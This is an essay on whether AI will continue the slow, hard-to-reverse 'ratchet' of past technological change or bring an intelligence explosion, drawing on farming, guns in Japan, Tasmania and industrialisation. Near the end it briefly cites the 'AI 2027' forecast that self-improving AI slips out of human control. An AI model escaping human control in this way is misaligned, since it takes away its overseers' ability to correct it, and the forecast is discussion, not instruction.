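# Gradual ratchet or intelligence explosion: two accounts of technological change

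## Two views of technological change, and the terms they use

People who study the long-run effects of technology disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will continue the pattern of past technological change or break with it. Some see AI as the latest step in a process that has been going on since the first farms, in which a new technology spreads, people rebuild their lives around it, and the older way of living becomes hard to recover. They compare this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Others expect a break because they think AI that can do AI research could speed up its own development and compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion.

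The case for the ratchet is that people have often lost the option of going back. A farming village that has outgrown the game and wild plants around it cannot return to hunting, and an industrial city cannot feed itself without engines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies "devoured older and more intimate forms of social organization", and they place AI in the same "Long Industrial Revolution". They think the Singularity began two centuries ago, as Shalizi had argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). On this view, AI may matter enormously, but its effects will come about as those of earlier technologies did, through messy conflicts between imperfect machines and existing institutions.

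The rival view starts from the fact that the tools of farming and industry multiplied muscle power but left all the inventing to the human brain, which set its pace. If machines take over the work of designing better machines, each improvement can shorten the wait for the next. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared this to evolution. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads, and minds running on faster hardware could open a similar gap over humans. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, also thought that no government could stop this, because advances in automation confer such an advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

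That last step, that competition removes the option of stopping, is a ratchet argument, so the two views overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. The ratchet view is mainly about whether a change can be undone, and the explosion view is mainly about how fast it comes, so a person could consistently accept both.

### Ratchet, singularity, explosion, takeoff

A ratchet is a process, fast or slow, that moves forward easily but is hard to reverse. Lenton and Scheffer (2023), in *Spread of the cycles*, identify one source of ratcheting: knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, so after a certain point a culture can hardly go back. *The technology ratchet* (Seth's Blog, 2015) gives a more absolute, popular version, in which a culture never abandons a useful technology it has adopted unless forced to from above. "Never" is too strong, since some early farmers went back to foraging.

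"Singularity" is more confusing, because writers use it in three senses. One comes from mathematics, where the word can mean a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. Applied to history, it means that some quantity grows to infinity by a finite date. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams made a forecast of roughly this kind in 1909. Extrapolating from the doubling of coal extraction, Adams expected the rate of technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

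Vinge used "singularity" differently, to mean a point beyond which prediction fails because "our models must be discarded". An older usage, singularity as rupture, concerns how people live. The mathematician Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

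One of these senses can apply without the others. Industry ruptured English village life without any quantity becoming infinite, and a rupture can be entirely foreseeable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, complained that people combine the ideas even though their strong forms contradict one another. If technology follows smooth curves, a forecaster can extend them to 2099, but that is impossible if nobody can foresee what a smarter mind would do. And if AI starts improving AI, progress may depart from the old curves.

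An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. The definition includes the cause of the acceleration, unlike the three senses of singularity, which describe possible results. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive it, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds the factories that make chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires training a new model, while each cycle of the chip-production loop requires building a factory.

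Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures its speed by economic growth, which avoids having to measure intelligence. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects it to double within 4 years before it first doubles within 1. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 19%, and later to 100%.

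### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument depends on the difference between exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, and hyperbolic growth, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. In the table, both series start at size 1 and take 10 years to double for the first time. The exponential series then keeps doubling every 10 years, while each doubling of the hyperbolic series takes half as long as the one before.

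| Size | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached | Time the hyperbolic series took for this doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 years |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 5 years |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 | 2.5 years |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 | 15 months |
| 32 | 50 | 19.4 | 7.5 months |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 | about a week |

The hyperbolic doublings take 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years in total, even though there are infinitely many of them, so the series passes every finite size before year 20. A curve through these points has the formula 20/(20 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. The formula expresses feedback because the percentage growth rate rises with size, from 5% a year at size 1 to 10% at size 2 and 20% at size 4.

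The difference is hard to see early on. In year 5 the hyperbolic series is at 1.33, slightly behind the exponential one at 1.41, even though only the hyperbolic series is heading for infinity. An exponential is finite at every date, so steady exponential progress contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. No real quantity becomes infinite either. When a formula predicts that one will, something it leaves out (land, energy, the time an experiment takes) must slow the growth first. A hyperbolic trend is therefore a reason to expect acceleration for a while, but it is a poor guide to where the trend ends.

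### Speed and reversibility

The speed of a change is weak evidence of whether people can undo it. Lenton and Scheffer report that Britain took nearly a century to halve its fertility from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, while China did so in 11 years, before the one-child policy. These durations do not show whether either country could return to large families.

| | Reversible | Hard to reverse |
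|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Early farming alongside foraging | Farming after the population outgrew what foraging could feed |
| **Fast** | Soviet central planning | Nuclear weapons |

Farming fills both slow cells because groups could give it up at first but later became dependent on it. When people were few, foraging often fed them better for the same effort. As their numbers rose, each extra hour of foraging brought in less, while early farmers with plenty of land got fairly constant returns. So some groups began to plant a little, and some of them later stopped. But farmland feeds more people per square kilometre than wild land does. Once a population had outgrown what foraging in the surrounding country could support, many people would have starved if it had gone back. Lenton and Scheffer call this lock-in a ratchet effect. The lock-in needed no dramatic event, and the people who crossed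 the threshold probably did not notice.

Nuclear weapons show that a ratchet can move suddenly. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the United States used two atomic bombs in August 1945. Even if governments dismantled their warheads, the knowledge of how to build them would remain. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats nuclear technology as the model of a risk with irreversible, global effects.

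Soviet planning is the opposite case. Around 1930, Stalin's government replaced most private farming and trade with central direction, a change as abrupt as any in peacetime. The planned economy spread to other countries but, in Lenton and Scheffer's account, failed to persist. Markets returned, but much of what planning had destroyed, including most of the peasant farms of the 1920s, did not, so even this cell of the grid holds only a partial reversal.

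Makrehchi raises a different objection to talk of past singularities, which is that societies eventually brought each disruptive shift under control through new norms and institutions. This is a fair point about rupture, and it counts against the view that people have no control over technology. It does not refute the ratchet account, though, because people may be unable to reverse a change even after they have learned to govern it. Factory laws, for example, made factories safer without restoring the cottage workshop.

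### Why fast does not mean discontinuous

A discontinuity is a single step that brings as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. For instance, the group finds a jump in computer chess ratings in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.)

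By that standard, the hyperbolic series in the table has no discontinuity, even in the week when it doubles from 512 to 1,024, because every step follows the same curve as the earlier ones. For the same reason, AI Impacts says that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", though the distinction might make no practical difference to people living through one. Whether growth looks discontinuous depends on which curve the observer expects. Someone who assumed that the 10-year doubling would continue would expect a size of about 3.4 in year 17.5 but find 8, which the exponential series reaches only in year 30. It would look like a jump of more than a decade because they had assumed the wrong curve.

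*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay, contrasts guns with nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus hit harder but fired more slowly and less accurately. Muskets and rifles followed, and progress sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution but remained continuous. A nuclear chain reaction has no weak early version, because it dies out below a critical threshold. The essay argues that a feedback loop alone would not make AI progress jump. AI would also need a threshold, with systems just below it nearly useless for improving AI and systems just above it able to continue the work unaided. If weaker systems already help a little and better ones help more, the rate of progress rises steadily.

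A smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because help from weaker AI brings human-level AI forward. People nevertheless called the smooth version "slow" for years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes this usage.

Charts of history produce the opposite illusion, making gradual change look instantaneous. World output over 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbolic curve, but the plot looks like a flat line followed by a near-vertical rise where industry begins. The shift to new manufacturing processes took from about 1760 to 1840, or three generations in Britain, and foragers and traditional farmers still live alongside industrial economies today. If 10,000 years fill a page 20 centimetres wide, those 80 years take up less than two millimetres. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a graph of British output on which the Industrial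 Revolution does not stand out. Calling a change "abrupt" therefore means little unless the timescale is specified.

### A quarrel about history

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are largely disputes about the history of technology. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it, and divide each camp into strong and weak forms by how much certainty its members claim. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics reject these particular forecasts, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

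The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued over whether technological growth can stay exponential. Kurzweil holds that each technology levels off but that its successors keep the overall trend exponential. Modis holds that all growth under competition eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve. Much of the data in Kurzweil's book came from Modis's research, so the two men made opposite forecasts from largely the same numbers. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long the flattening would take. S-curve forecasts can also set the limit too low. Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

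Fisher and Severini identify three questions behind such disagreements: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation outpaces bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next one easier and growth accelerates. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument because their view depends on favourable answers to all three questions. They add that belief in AGI can help bring it about by pushing companies and states to race for it.

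Fisher and Severini argue persuasively that people's forecasts rely heavily on unstated views of history, but they go too far in saying that the answers to these questions are "not liable to scientific proof". If a machine does the work of an AI researcher, research speeds up whether or not philosophers agree to call the machine intelligent. Whether innovations outpace bottlenecks can also be partly measured. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That estimate counts against acceleration if research effort grows slowly, but much less so if AI can multiply that effort faster than the problems get harder.

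Evidence can therefore help settle several questions between the two accounts. Do technologies close off the ways of life they replace, or only make them harder to maintain? Were the great transitions of the past abrupt when counted in years? Does AI that improves AI create a feedback loop that earlier technologies lacked, and is it strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research? When capability increases suddenly, how long do firms, governments and households take to adapt?

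## How a technology makes the way of life it replaced hard to restore

A mechanical ratchet has a catch that drops behind each tooth and stops the wheel from slipping back. If technology works like a ratchet, something in society has to act as the catch and keep people from returning to an earlier way of life. Writers have proposed at least five candidates: larger populations, rivalry between groups, the advantage of using what everybody else uses, surroundings rebuilt to suit the new technology, and accumulating knowledge. Some prevent a return far more reliably than others, and each fails under particular conditions.

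### Population

The more a farming population has outgrown what foraging can support, the harder it is to give up farming. *Approaching prehistoric demography* (Schmidt, Hilpert and colleagues, 2020) estimated population densities from the clustering of sites, the distances over which foragers carried stone for tools, and the number of houses in farming settlements. It put Europe's last Palaeolithic foragers at 0.0025 people per square kilometre, or about 6,000 people in 2.3 million square kilometres. Central Europe's first farmers, a little over 7,000 years ago, reached 0.6 people per square kilometre, 240 times the foragers' density.

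That comparison is rough, since the farming figure comes from a region of only 38,000 square kilometres and the climate had warmed in between. The gap is smaller in the Near East, where *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (Müller and Diachenko, 2019) uses an estimate of 0.31 foragers per square kilometre, compared with about 5.5 farmers in 6500 BCE and 37.5 in 3000 BCE.

On those figures, a district of 1,000 square kilometres would have held 310 foragers, and later 5,500 farmers. If the farmers had gone back to foraging, the land would have fed about one in 18 of them. Even if the forager estimate is five times too low, about 70% would have had nothing to eat, and by 3000 BCE the share would have been 96%.

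The option of returning to foraging disappeared gradually after farming arrived. The University of Cambridge's *New mathematical modelling approach provides insight into the pivotal role of demography* estimates that foragers and farmers shared the same regions for up to 400 years in eastern Iberia and about 800 years in Denmark and on the Japanese island of Kyushu. The option can also reopen when a district loses most of its people, because there is room for foragers again. Early farming populations in Europe often grew quickly and then collapsed within a few centuries.

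### Competition

A group that would gladly give up a technology may be unable to because of its neighbours. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1995) imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all have peace if they all choose it, but one aggressive tribe is enough to end it. The aggressor's methods spread whether it wipes out a neighbour, conquers and absorbs it, drives it off its land, or leads it to copy those methods to survive.

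Schmookler applies the same reasoning to tools and institutions. Iron makers prevail over people who have only copper, riders over people on foot, and tightly led societies over looser ones, so culture moves in an "unchosen direction". On OpEdNews, he gives the example of Japan in the late 19th century, which had to industrialise or be carved up by European powers like other Asian countries. In this account, a technology can spread even if nobody likes it. Vinge argues similarly when he warns that a ban on automation only lets someone else get it first.

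The argument applies only to technologies that help one group overpower or outsell another, such as guns and railways, so it cannot explain why people stopped lighting their homes with candles. It also assumes that no authority stands above the rival groups. Schmookler (2017) therefore proposes in *Better Human Story # 5* that societies reduce, and eventually end, the anarchy between them. Isolation also removes the pressure from rivals while it lasts.

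### Increasing returns

A technology can also become entrenched without any conflict. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people with different tastes who choose one at a time, in random order, between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them.

In an invented example of the model, half of the people lean towards technology A and half towards B. Each person values the technology they lean towards at 10 points and the other at 7, and each technology gains a point for every person already using it. Someone who leans towards B will therefore choose B until A is more than three users ahead.

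| Arrival | Leans towards | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Users afterwards (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | B | 10 | 11 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4–2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 | A | 15 | 9 | A | 6–2 |
| 9 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 7–2 |
| 10 | B | 14 | 12 | A | 8–2 |

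The ninth person prefers B but gets more from A, and everyone who comes later will also get more from A. If more people who preferred B had happened to arrive early, the market would have locked in to B instead. Arthur showed in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that such accidents need not cancel out over time under increasing returns.

The winner may be the worse technology. Suppose that B would have gained two points, instead of one, for each user after its tenth. With 30 users it would be worth 60 points to people who lean towards it and 57 to everyone else, while A with 30 users is worth 40 and 37. Nobody discovers this, because B never gets past two users. The subsidy needed to draw people to B also grows quickly. After the tenth arrival, a little over 3 points would persuade the next B-leaning newcomer to choose B, but once A has 100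 users, it would take more than 95.

Railway gauges work this way. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway the more connecting lines use it. Yet in 1886 the railways of the American South, which had used a wider gauge than most of the country, agreed to change together and shifted the rails on about 11,500 miles of track in two days. The people in Arthur's model choose alone, but companies that can coordinate can escape a lock-in by paying to convert. Increasing returns also protect whichever technology is ahead, so they can keep a new technology out as easily as they keep an old one from returning.

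### Rebuilt surroundings and lost skills

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the process in which people take up a technology as a means to some end and later adjust their ends to suit what the technology does well. For instance, an electricity company that built power stations to meet demand may start promoting electric heating to keep the stations busy.

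When shops, schools and jobs are within walking distance, a household that buys a car gains a convenience. As the neighbours buy cars too, the shops move to the edge of town and the bus company, short of passengers, cancels the route. The household now needs the car for trips it used to make on foot. Selling it would not restore the earlier way of life, because other people's choices have removed the nearby shops and the bus route.

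One technology can create the need for a long chain of others. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes the historian David Landes on the Industrial Revolution. Textile machines created a demand for steam engines and coal, the engines and machines required iron, and moving all these goods required railways. Skills can also disappear. A craft that takes years to learn survives only while masters have pupils, so a single generation without pupils can end it.

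A society can rebuild its surroundings if it is willing to spend the money. Dutch cities made room for cars in the 1950s and 1960s. After protests over road deaths in the 1970s, they spent decades building cycle paths, and people in the Netherlands now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. They also own far more cars than they did in 1970, so the rebuilding revived cycling without restoring the cities of 1950.

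### Knowledge that accumulates

The psychologist Michael Tomasello used the term "ratchet effect" for the way people copy one another accurately enough to preserve an improvement until somebody adds the next. Chimpanzees also invent techniques and pick up habits from one another, but they seldom seem to build one improvement on another. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), Tomasello argued that preserving improvements is harder than inventing them.

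Herbert Simon's fable of two watchmakers, which Kelly retells, helps explain why a setback rarely wipes out everything. One watchmaker assembles 1,000 parts in a single run and has to start again whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable groups of ten parts first, so an interruption undoes at most one group. In the same way, a society that loses a complicated technique can fall back on the simpler ones people developed it from.

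Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that a society's hold on its knowledge depends on how many people share it. In Henrich's model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies turn out worse than the original. A few turn out better, through luck or experiment, and a larger group produces more of these. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

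−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. Difficult skills have a high α. If β is 1, a skill with an α of 4 survives in any group of at least 31 learners, while one with an α of 7 needs about 616. A population that shrinks from 1,000 learners to 200 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, add that large populations also have more inventors. More people then means better technology, which in turn feeds more people.

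Accumulated knowledge lets people continue a new way of life, but it does not prevent them from returning to the old one, since people who know how to farm can still hunt. One of the other mechanisms must explain why an industrial country cannot return to cottage workshops.

### Kelly's four reversals

If these mechanisms are strong, reversals should be rare. Kelly lists four cases in which people lost or gave up a working technology, and finds them fascinating because they are "so scarce", but his list does not hold up well when checked.

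The recipe for Greek fire, a Byzantine incendiary weapon, was lost, but Kelly places the weapon's invention in the 6th century, about a hundred years too early. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, was also lost. Kelly is wrong that nothing matched its gearing until the 18th century, since Giovanni de' Dondi finished a comparably intricate astronomical clock in 1364. Kelly also says that no Arabic copy of al-Razi's great medical encyclopaedia has ever turned up, but Arabic manuscripts survive, including one dated 1094, and scholars in Hyderabad published a printed edition in the 20th century. Finally, Kelly says that Commodore Perry forced the gun's return to Japan in 1879, but Perry arrived in 1853 and died in 1858.

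A short list of known lost technologies is weak evidence that such losses are rare. Historians know of the Antikythera mechanism because sponge divers found a shipwreck in 1900, and most forgotten devices have left no such remains.

The most important case is Japan, the standard example of a society that renounced a weapon. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had beaten the sword in Japan by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from them for more than 200 years. The reviewer called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's claim that a no-growth economy is compatible with a prosperous life.

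Japanese historians reject the story, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings. The "sword hunt" of 1588 required villagers to hand over firearms and other weapons, but its main purpose was to stop them from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Villagers kept their guns to hunt and protect crops. One lord counted 1,630 firearms among the villagers in major parts of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200. In 1745, the 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns.

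Japan gave up war for two centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, had defeated their last serious rivals by 1615. They restricted foreign trade and licensed gunmakers, whose output fell as orders declined, and gun design changed little. This history fits Schmookler's argument better than Perrin's, because the pressure to improve weapons ended with the rivalry and returned when Perry's warships arrived.

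Japan disarmed its civilians only after 1945, under an occupying army. According to Enomoto, the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and nearly 900,000 swords by March 1946. A country can therefore give up most of its privately owned guns if an authority is strong enough to take them from everyone at once.

### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the 18th century, the Tasmanians had only about two dozen kinds of tool. Henrich lists things they had probably lost or never developed, including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets and spear-throwers. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. From about 3,500 years ago they found none. Henrich argues that the isolated population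 had become too small to maintain its most difficult skills.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute nearly every step of this argument. They say the bone point is the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that it was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. People in small societies also learn mainly from their parents, whereas the learners in Henrich's model copy the best expert. When the critics changed that assumption, the link between population size and skill disappeared.

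Wider tests of whether population size affects the complexity of a society's tools have had mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and six of them found no effect of population. Mark Collard, a co-author of the critique, had earlier studied 40 groups of farmers and herders with Ruttle and other colleagues. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) reports that the larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits. In the experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people built paper planes after seeing earlier participants' work. The planes improved over the generations when each person learned from one earlier participant, but not when they learned from two or four.

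The critics have the better case on Tasmania, because a theory about losing hard skills poorly explains the loss of an easy one. Either way, the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and had not resumed 3,500 years later. If they decided that bone points were not worth the trouble, that is evidence against the popular claim that no culture drops a useful technology unless somebody forces it to.

### People who stopped farming

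The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesian farmers who settled the cold Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, around 1500. Their tropical crops would not grow there, so they lived on seals, fish and shellfish. The archaeobotanists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller have argued that early farmers in Britain took up cereals around 4000 BCE, largely abandoned them within several centuries, and relied on livestock and wild hazelnuts until the Bronze Age. Other archaeologists doubt that this happened everywhere in Britain. In 18th-century North America, the Cheyenne left their maize-growing villages to hunt bison on the plains once they had horses.

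These people had land to spare. The Moriori numbered about 2,000, the British population had probably fallen by the time cereals declined, and the Cheyenne moved into thinly settled country. The population mechanism predicts this, since a small population can still return to its earlier way of life.

The Moriori also had a law against killing, which lasted as long as nobody else could reach them. In 1835 some 900 Māori arrived with guns. The Moriori met in council and decided not to fight, and the invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Their history closely matches Schmookler's parable.

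### Impossible, or only expensive?

Ways of life can be hard to restore for very different reasons. The obstacle to whole societies living by foraging again is physical. At the Near Eastern density of 0.31 people per square kilometre, all the ice-free land on Earth would feed about 40 million foragers, roughly half of one percent of the people now alive. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a return within a lifetime would mean mass starvation. A slow decline in births could make a return possible over many centuries without anyone starving.

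When competition keeps a technology in use, abandoning it is physically easy but dangerous to do alone. Armies could quickly destroy their guns if they trusted one another to do the same. A common standard, such as a railway gauge, is the weakest barrier to going back, because its users can change it whenever enough of them agree to share the cost.

A few people may still be able to live in a way that a whole society no longer can. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, where their church communities decide which technologies to accept. Most drive horse-drawn buggies and don't use grid electricity. They can live this way partly because the United States defends their farms and buys their furniture, and because the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The arrangement would be hard to extend to everyone, partly because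 draft animals need so much land for feed. Around 1915, when the country had 100 million people, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules.

Old tools survive far more often than the ways of life that depended on them. Kelly points out that smiths still forge swords and people still sew quilts by hand, but these examples concern objects. A hobbyist with a handloom has the cottage weaver's tool but not the weaver's income, neighbours or place in the village.

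### The charge of determinism

Many historians distrust this argument because it sounds like technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and determines how society changes. Japan's history supports their suspicion. The matchlock went from being a battlefield weapon in 1575 to a farm tool in 1700 because of politics. Enomoto traces the restraint on guns to decisions by the central government, regional lords and villages, one of which refused to renew a man's permission to use his gun because his neighbours thought him selfish.

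This criticism is fair for some versions of the ratchet. Kelly describes technology as a system that organises itself and has needs of its own. He bases this partly on a computer simulation by Arthur in which random combinations of simple logic elements kept producing the same complex patterns. That result is about circuits and gives no reason to think that a society cannot refuse a machine.

The ratchet account does not need such claims. All five mechanisms work through people's decisions, and in Arthur's model nobody can predict which technology will dominate. The account requires only that some decisions make later ones harder. For example, a person may freely take out a thirty-year mortgage, which then makes it harder to move.

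The weakness of this reply is that a writer can use it to explain any persistence or reversal after the fact, because there are five mechanisms to choose from and a way of releasing each. To make a useful forecast, the writer has to specify in advance which mechanism will hold and what would release it. Population densities make that possible for farming. It is much harder for a technology that is still spreading, because the dependence that would make it hard to give up may not have formed yet.

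## The claim that singularities have already happened

If ordinary technologies can close off a way of life, then a singularity, in the sense of a rupture, may already have happened. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in a November 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. (In physics, an observer's past light-cone contains every event that could already have affected them.) Shalizi wrote that the Singularity has happened, that people call it the industrial revolution, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and gave no figures. Most of the post lists six things that people expect of a future Singularity, nearly all followed by the single word "Check".

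One item on the list is about prediction failing and the other five are about rupture, so the thesis does not depend on any quantity becoming infinite.

### Shalizi's checklist

The list begins with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses fail when they extrapolate. In 1798, for example, Thomas Malthus calculated that Britain's food supply could grow in a century from enough for 7 million people to enough for 35 million at best, while an unchecked population would reach 112 million. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, notes the irony that this reasoning was ceasing to apply in Malthus's own country just as he published it. By 1901 Great Britain had about 37 million people, who ate better than their great-grandparents and bought most of their wheat from abroad. Malthus had not foreseen the railways and steamships that carried it.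 The item holds, although forecasters have also failed to see a century ahead in quieter times.

Shalizi next lists a disorienting transformation of ecology, mentality and social organisation. Around 1800, by Wrigley's figures, 27.5% of English people lived in towns of at least 5,000. By 1851 half the population of England and Wales was urban, and by 1911 nearly four-fifths. The ecology changed too. Collectors caught the first dark peppered moth in Manchester in 1848. Soot made dark moths much harder for birds to see, and as a result they made up 98% of the local population by 1895. But part of the social change came before the factories. The Dutch, who relied on windmills and peat for energy, were more urban in 1700 than the English were in 1800, and only about 40% of their workforce farmed in the 1670s.

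Of these items, the "annihilation" of space and time comes closest to being literally true. Londoners learned of Abraham Lincoln's assassination in 1865 about twelve days late, because the news crossed the Atlantic by ship. A working cable opened the next year, and when an assassin shot President Garfield in 1881, Londoners knew the same day. Bristol kept its own time, ten minutes behind London's, until 1852, when trains and telegraphs had made the difference a nuisance.

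The claim that people "embraced" a fusion with machines is much weaker. In the years before the First World War, the Futurist poet Filippo Marinetti told readers to prepare for the merging of man and motor. But a century earlier English textile workers had smashed machines, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic commentary, treats the fusion as a collective one, in which whole societies came to depend on complex machinery. That is true of industrial Britain, but Vinge meant a more literal fusion, through interfaces so close that their users count as superhumanly intelligent.

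Shalizi also lists the creation of vast, inhuman systems for processing information, meaning markets and bureaucracies. Industry made such systems larger and faster, but it did not create them. Chinese officials counted more than 57 million people in 2 CE with brushes and strips of wood or bamboo. In 1890 American census clerks punched the details of nearly 63 million people onto cards, and electric machines counted them.

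Finally, Shalizi says these networks have an "implacable drive" to expand, avoiding the word "purpose" because it would make them sound too human. World exports rose from about 1% of world output in 1820 to 8% in 1913. Then wars, tariffs and the Depression pushed the share below 6% by 1950, and Russia largely left the market system. The share later passed its 1913 peak, so the drive was strong, but people could and did interrupt it.

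Taken together, the items are too easy to satisfy. The Sumerian cities of around 3000 BCE had new bureaucracies, a new technology for storing information and a transformed landscape, and they tended to absorb their neighbours. Shalizi sets no threshold for "massive" or "vast". The list is a good reminder of how strange the nineteenth century was, but it can't distinguish one era of upheaval from another.

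### DeLong on work and necessity

The closing date is harder to defend than anything on the list. In 1918 more than a quarter of American workers still farmed, most of Asia had barely begun to industrialise, and nobody had an antibiotic or an electronic computer. The economic historian Brad DeLong agrees with Shalizi that the Singularity lies in the past but thinks the transformation is incomplete. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he describes a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns. When he wrote, only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000 a year.

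DeLong's argument is mainly about work. Throughout history, typical people spent their days getting food, making cloth and building shelter by hand. In the richest societies, few people now do any of these things, and those who do mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research, or handle the paperwork and symbols that coordinate billions of workers. These societies produce enough food, clothing and shelter that nobody in them needs to go without, which DeLong describes as leaving "the realm of necessity".

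Faster economic change also affects how people write history. Before 1800, DeLong says, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background. They had to look across perhaps 500 years to see it change. Since about 1750, economic change has been central to the history.

Under DeLong's standard, the thesis can be measured by counting farmers. They made up roughly three-quarters of the American workforce in 1800 and make up less than 2% today, but about a quarter of the world's workers still farm. By that standard, the rupture is over in some countries and still in progress in others, so no single end date fits all of them.

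### The Long Industrial Revolution

In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the political scientist Farrell quotes the 2010 post at length and then proposes to "dump" its claim that the singularity ended in 1918. Farrell instead treats mechanised workshops, electrification, computers and AI as successive steps in one "Slow Singularity". Shalizi has since dropped the end date too. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi described a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is still going on after two centuries, with AI as a further stage.

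Farrell offered this as an alternative to two forecasts that dominated debate in 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that AI that improves AI will slip out of human control within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Farrell thinks both overlook how strange the earlier changes were and how much people fought over them.

The new dating removes an obvious error but makes the thesis harder to test. Historians can examine a claim that something ended in 1918, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that an open-ended transformation had stopped, or that AI was not part of it.

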